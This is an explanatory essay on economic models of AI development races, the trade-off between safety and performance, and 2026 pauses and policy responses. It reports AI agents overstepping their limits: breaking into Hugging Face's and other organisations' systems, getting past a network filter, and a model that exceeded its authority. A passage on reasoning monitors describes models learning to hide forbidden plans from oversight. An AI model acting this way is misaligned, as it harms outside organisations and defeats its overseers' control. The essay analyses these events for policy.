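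In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a simple model that many later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

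The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A successful winner gets 1, and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it on average. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

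s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
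| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls when teams don't know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a smaller lead means less caution.

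The model's results depend largely on the minus sign in the score, c − s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes it as an assumption that safety is costly and slows a team down. The model doesn't test this assumption. If the score is instead c − k·s, where k is the speed a team gives up for complete safety, the same steps give s = μ/(k·e·n). With two teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% at k = 1 and 33% at k = 0.75. At k = 0.5 or below, both teams choose complete safety, although it still slows them down. Five teams would do so only at k = 0.2 or below.

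Bova and colleagues propose reducing the enmity instead, through a windfall clause under which companies promise to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If two fully hostile teams pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, their enmity falls to 0.5, and the chance of disaster in the last column falls from 67% to 42%. The proposal relies on the winner keeping its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall that large might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

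### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model for testing whether making safety easier to achieve helps when safety slows developers down. Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped build it, explains that each company chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve. A company that keeps the same performance becomes safer, but it can also build a more capable and riskier system to beat its rivals, which is a competitive form of risk compensation.

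Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write down a related model in which the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

A·Xᵅ / pᶿ.

X is the computing power a developer uses for safety, α is how quickly safety improves as X increases, A is the productivity of safety work, and p is the system's performance. The exponent θ is how fast safety gets harder as performance rises. Suppose a breakthrough doubles A while X stays the same. If θ is 1, doubling performance cancels the whole safety benefit. If θ is 2, a 41% increase in performance cancels it, and any larger increase leaves the system more dangerous than before the breakthrough.

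Modeling Cooperation thinks such a rise in total risk is very unlikely in practice. In its model, the risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Losing part of the breakthrough's benefit is much more likely. Companies lose none of it if further performance is already prohibitively expensive, because they can then use the breakthrough only for safety. Oddly, a small breakthrough may therefore help most when developers are reckless, since careful developers have more room to increase performance.

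Cheaper computing power can also reduce safety. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 9 to 1) and quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. If each improves with the square root of spending and θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical competitors, a higher price for computing power improves safety only when θ is above a threshold, which is 1 in this example.

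They also allow θ to be negative, so that better performance makes safety easier. Their example is driverless cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars perform well and avoid crashes. But they add that letting an existing car drive on city streets as well as highways makes the same level of safety more expensive. A developer may therefore face little conflict while improving a system but a serious one when deciding where to release it.

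### Who pays for an accident

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the race models. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which helps it take business from its competitors.

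Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it can't recover the full value of its safety work through its fees. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety levels raise investment, without the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found for weak rules.

Spending more than the level that maximises the agencies' combined profit doesn't mean they spend enough to protect the public. The model also excludes catastrophes and assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the chatbot less useful. Still, it correctly shows that a company has a commercial reason to prevent mistakes that would lose it customers. That reason doesn't extend to catastrophes in which rivals lose as much as the company at fault, because being more careful than they are brings it no advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate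 Humanity* (2026) likewise warns that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and demand for reliable systems can change the result.

### An experiment with a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment that 340 participants completed. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

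The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

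The paper's formulas give the following average earnings for players who make the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players do far better if both choose Safe, and neither gains by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. But if the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who switches to Safe earns even less than by staying Unsafe. Players in the 60% and 90% groups therefore mostly needed confidence that their rival would also choose Safe.

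Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would take fewer risks at 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose it 64.0% of the time. That difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

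The paper's title rests on a later, exploratory analysis, which gives only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048). In the other, the increase was 27% and not statistically significant. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, since those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

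The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In both full versions, a player who had chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the kind of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allowed for some pairs being riskier overall than others.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made players act less safely than they would have alone. It also assumed a trade-off between speed and safety, as Armstrong and colleagues did, by making Unsafe development faster. The setback hurt only the winner, while a real accident can also hurt people outside the race.

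### What a common limit on speed could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds developers up. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI systems more capable.

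Each month with a powerful model in use carries some risk, and so does each step to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Safety research gradually reduces both risks. Slowing down gives that research more time, but it also means more months of exposure to the models already in use.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
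|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend 50%. The other rows show what follows if those assumptions are right, and Gan calls the whole calibration illustrative. Under the unlimited common rule, capability research nearly stops, and progress continues largely because the companies' computing power doubles every six months.

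Two forces drive the race in this model. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants the prize for being early. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts its measure of total danger by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of companies, r is their monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With Gan's figures, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

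Whether the prize or the companies' neglect of the danger to others matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the companies' neglect matters more.

One careful company can't do much alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their own research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

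In Gan's model, competing companies also respond to a safety breakthrough by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace. Because the companies speed up, it falls only to 66%, which erases about a quarter of the gain.

All of this assumes that extra time improves safety. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to risk, and in Gan's model even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster development can lower total risk when the current level of technology is itself dangerous. If that level carries a 1% risk each year and a safer one is ten years away, arriving in five years avoids about five percentage points of risk. Whether that justifies the speed depends on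 how much risk the faster route adds. People who disagree about pacing may disagree about how much safety researchers can learn in the extra months.

### Designs that serve both ends

In every model above that includes a trade-off, the size of the trade-off is an assumption. That size is hard to measure, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called such trade-offs poorly understood. In its examples, training an assistant to be more harmless may make it less helpful, and one method of safety training appears to hold up better in unfamiliar situations but makes the AI's answers less varied.

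Shah and colleagues, whose paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, accept that safer designs can reduce performance. They recommend improving safe designs until choosing them sacrifices little performance, and add that some design choices might improve both safety and performance. They also recommend that developers measure these effects in conditions as close as possible to real use, for example by comparing systems that reason in a form people can read with systems that don't.

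Readable reasoning is a good candidate for a design that helps developers with both speed and safety. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which often helps them with hard problems because they can build on earlier steps. It also gives a person or another program a chance to spot a bad plan before the model carries it out.

Writing out reasoning takes time, though. If a model spends 20 seconds reasoning before each action and 5 seconds carrying it out, an agent that skipped the reasoning would act five times as often. Reasoning therefore mainly improves the quality of the work rather than its speed, unless it prevents enough mistakes to save more than 20 seconds per action.

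The safety benefit also depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what determines its choice. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a forbidden plan, they may teach it to leave the plan out. A more capable model may also need fewer written steps, or work in a shorthand that people can't follow.

Suppose an agent plans something forbidden in one task in 1,000, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90% of those plans. One task in 10,000 then goes wrong unnoticed. If a new version works 30% faster but its reasoning is so terse that the monitor catches only 60%, 4 tasks in 10,000 go wrong unnoticed. Because the agent also completes more tasks per hour, unnoticed failures per hour rise by a factor of 5.2. Customers would notice the extra speed immediately, but only someone who tested the monitor on known bad plans would notice that it was missing more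 of them.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards against severe risks. In the old version, the company promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader's caution similarly depends on the size of its lead when everyone knows who is ahead.

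In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

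Both companies then paused some, but not all, of their development. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

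OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. This pause was much broader than the August one and had no end date. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

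OpenAI also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

### Counting the delay

These events appear to support the argument that safety saves time, because failures of control stopped work for weeks. Testing that argument would require comparing the delay from the pauses with the delay that stronger controls would have caused beforehand.

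Suppose that properly isolating the agents before the July test would have taken x weeks and had a probability q of preventing the breach. If the breach led only to the two-week pause, the work would have saved time on average when x was less than 2q. With an even chance of success, the limit would have been one week. If the breach also contributed to a later eight-week stoppage, the limit would rise to five weeks at the same odds. The calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which is a better reason for the controls than OpenAI's schedule.

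Nobody knows x or q. Stronger isolation might have taken two days, or it might have taken months and still missed the route the agents found. The length of a pause is also a poor measure of lost progress, because engineers and computers can do other work during it. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers within weeks of the August pause. It might have reached them sooner without the pause, or a second serious incident might have delayed it further.

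The pauses may also have prevented accidents, but there would be no record of those. The September incident shows that the changes OpenAI had made by then weren't enough, but it doesn't show how many other incidents they prevented.

GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to classify. Its release was delayed because tests showed that it exceeded its authority. The delay resulted from the failure to build a model that stayed within its authority, though a critic of safety rules could also blame the rules. Releasing the model on time would have been faster only if customers could have used it without serious trouble.

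How much a pause harms a company also depends on its rivals' progress in the meantime. Losing two weeks does little harm if competitors lose two weeks for similar reasons, but it may do more if they use the time to take the company's customers, which is the fear the race models are based on.

### Who is willing to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That fits Gan's model, in which a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors for a fairly small reduction in risk.

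Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Both men lead companies near the front of AI development, and a limit that slowed everyone equally would tend to keep them there. That is a reason to have someone else set the limit, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Gan also notes that an agreement among competitors could raise problems under competition law.

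Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. If each company can recognise a dangerous model and has enough reason to hold it back, individual delays may be sufficient. They work less well when the danger falls mostly on other people or when a company expects its rivals to release anyway.

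The US government has declined to set a pace for AI development. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

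In Gan's model, the accord therefore leaves the race as fast as before. It could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If every company raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also race harder. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce it to 4%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

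Outside evaluators could make a common limit easier to keep. If all companies slow down equally, any one can gain by secretly speeding up, so each needs evidence that the others are complying. Similarly, players at the higher risk levels in the racing experiment did best when both stayed safe, but each had to worry about what the other would do.

What evaluators disclose would affect the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams that are nearly level neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and neglecting safety almost guarantees victory. Both results concern the disclosure of capabilities rather than safety practices. An evaluator could confirm that a company had isolated its agents and kept to an agreed pace without revealing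 to rivals how good the company's next model was.
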